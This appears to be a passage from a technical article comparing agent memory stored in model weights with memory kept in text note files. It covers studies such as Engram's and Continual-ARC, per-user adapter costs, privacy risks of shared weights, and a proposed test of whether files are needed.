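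Agents then continued to explore and edit the notes. After 23 million tokens of edits, the model trained on the original notes still beat an untrained model. Engram concludes that the trained model had learned general strategies, such as which notes to read and when to check the original documents. For example, if a new engineer asked which of two setup guides to follow, a good agent would read in the notes that one is outdated, then open the current one for the exact commands.

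The model may also have learned some facts about each workspace, since the training and test questions covered the same material. But if its gains had come mainly from memorizing the original notes, heavy editing should have removed much of the benefit.

Engram also compared training with notes to training without them, which is the most direct test of whether weights can replace files. It concluded that training adds to the benefits of text memory. That would make little sense if the model trained without notes had done just as well. The main results therefore support using both training and notes, but they come from one company and from models much smaller than the leading ones.

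An earlier example of the same approach is *mem-agent*, a 4-billion-parameter model that Dria trained with reinforcement learning to keep a user's details in readable linked files. Dria reports that only a 235-billion-parameter model rivaled *mem-agent* on Dria's own benchmark for the task. Developers could extend this training by having a model write notes after one task, giving it a related task, and rewarding it for success on both. The model would then learn to write notes that help with later tasks, and the notes would still be text.

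### What to keep in weights and what to keep in text

The case for learning in weights is strongest for skills and judgment, because they are hard to put into words. In both Continual-ARC and Engram's experiment, training improved performance on tasks the model had not seen. Some skills are better stored as files, though. An agent that has worked out a reliable way to test the web service can save it as a script and run it exactly the same way next time.

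The choice is less clear for stable domain knowledge, such as how a law firm structures its contracts. Training can make this knowledge available without a search, which helps when the agent doesn't realize it needs to look something up. Training is easier to justify if thousands of questions draw on the same knowledge. But a model that learns documents through its weights still tends to answer less accurately than one that reads them, and Engram's main reported gains came from using notes better. Although Engram sells training, its work with Harvey, a legal AI company, combines knowledge in weights with notes and document search.

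Facts that change belong in text. A team can replace the commit hash of the current release in seconds, while a trained model would need another update and might still produce the old answer. An agent still has to notice when a note is out of date, and Bronsdon gives the example of an agent that did worse with old notes than with no memory. Engram's model didn't need retraining each time the notes changed, which is another reason to keep facts outside the weights.

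Private facts also belong in text, stored separately for each user, because developers still can't reliably confirm that they have erased a fact from weights. If several people share one trained model, something one person told it could reach another. Lenton and colleagues raised this risk but didn't measure it, because their puzzles contain no personal information.

The case for keeping memory files is clearest for exact strings. A file can store a commit hash perfectly in a few dozen bytes, and training the hash into weights offers no benefit that would justify the risk of an error.

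An agent could use both files and weights for a user's preferences, keeping stated rules, such as the dislike of the date library, in a file and unstated habits in an adapter. The file would take precedence when the two conflict.

### The cost of separate weights for each user

Storage is a small part of the cost. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing LoRA adapters of the sizes given earlier for a million users would cost about $170 to $1,100 a month in total.

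Training costs much more than writing memory files, and one person may not use an agent enough to recover the cost. If training an adapter costs $1,000 and saves 5 cents per question, it pays for itself after 20,000 questions. A company that asks 10,000 questions a day would recover the cost in two days, but a person who asks ten a day would need about five and a half years. Methods that generate an adapter in one pass would reduce this cost, though they have so far worked best on short documents and small models.

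A company also has to repeat the training whenever it changes the base model. If training costs 5 to 30 percent as much as building the notes, a company that changes models four times a year would spend 20 to 120 percent of the notes' original cost on retraining each year. The notes need upkeep too, but a new model can use them immediately.

Sharing weights between users would spread the cost and might produce a better agent. In Continual-ARC, each user brought 25 different puzzle rules. The saving on new rules rose from 0.29 with one user to 0.40 with two and was 0.39 with four. Lorica puts the success rate with two users at about 62 percent. Sharing gave the model more varied experience, but it also creates a risk of leaks between users. Engram's founders favor an adapter for each workspace. This is a reasonable compromise if everyone in the workspace may see the same documents, but a shared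 adapter would be a poor place to store one employee's private conversations.

### What would show that files are unnecessary

A convincing test would follow agents through several months of real work and then compare three versions of them: one with trained weights and files, one with the same weights but no files, and one with files but no training on that work. The version without files would also have to lose access to its old logs, which it could otherwise search.

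Memory files would be unnecessary for an agent's work if it did as well with learning in weights alone as with both, at a similar total cost. The test would have to include new problems, facts that had changed several times, and strings such as a commit hash mentioned once weeks earlier. The agent would need to do as well without files on each of these, because an average score could hide a failure on one. It would also have to accept a correction without losing other knowledge, and delete a private fact so thoroughly that indirect questions couldn't recover it.

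No published test meets these conditions. Continual Learning Bench accepts any kind of learning system, so researchers could add one that updates its weights, but the benchmark's series of tasks would need to be much longer. Continual-ARC already compares learning in weights with learning in text, but researchers would need to add facts that agents have to recall.

Even if an agent passed, its owner might still want text records to check what it had learned, and would need the old logs to train its replacement.
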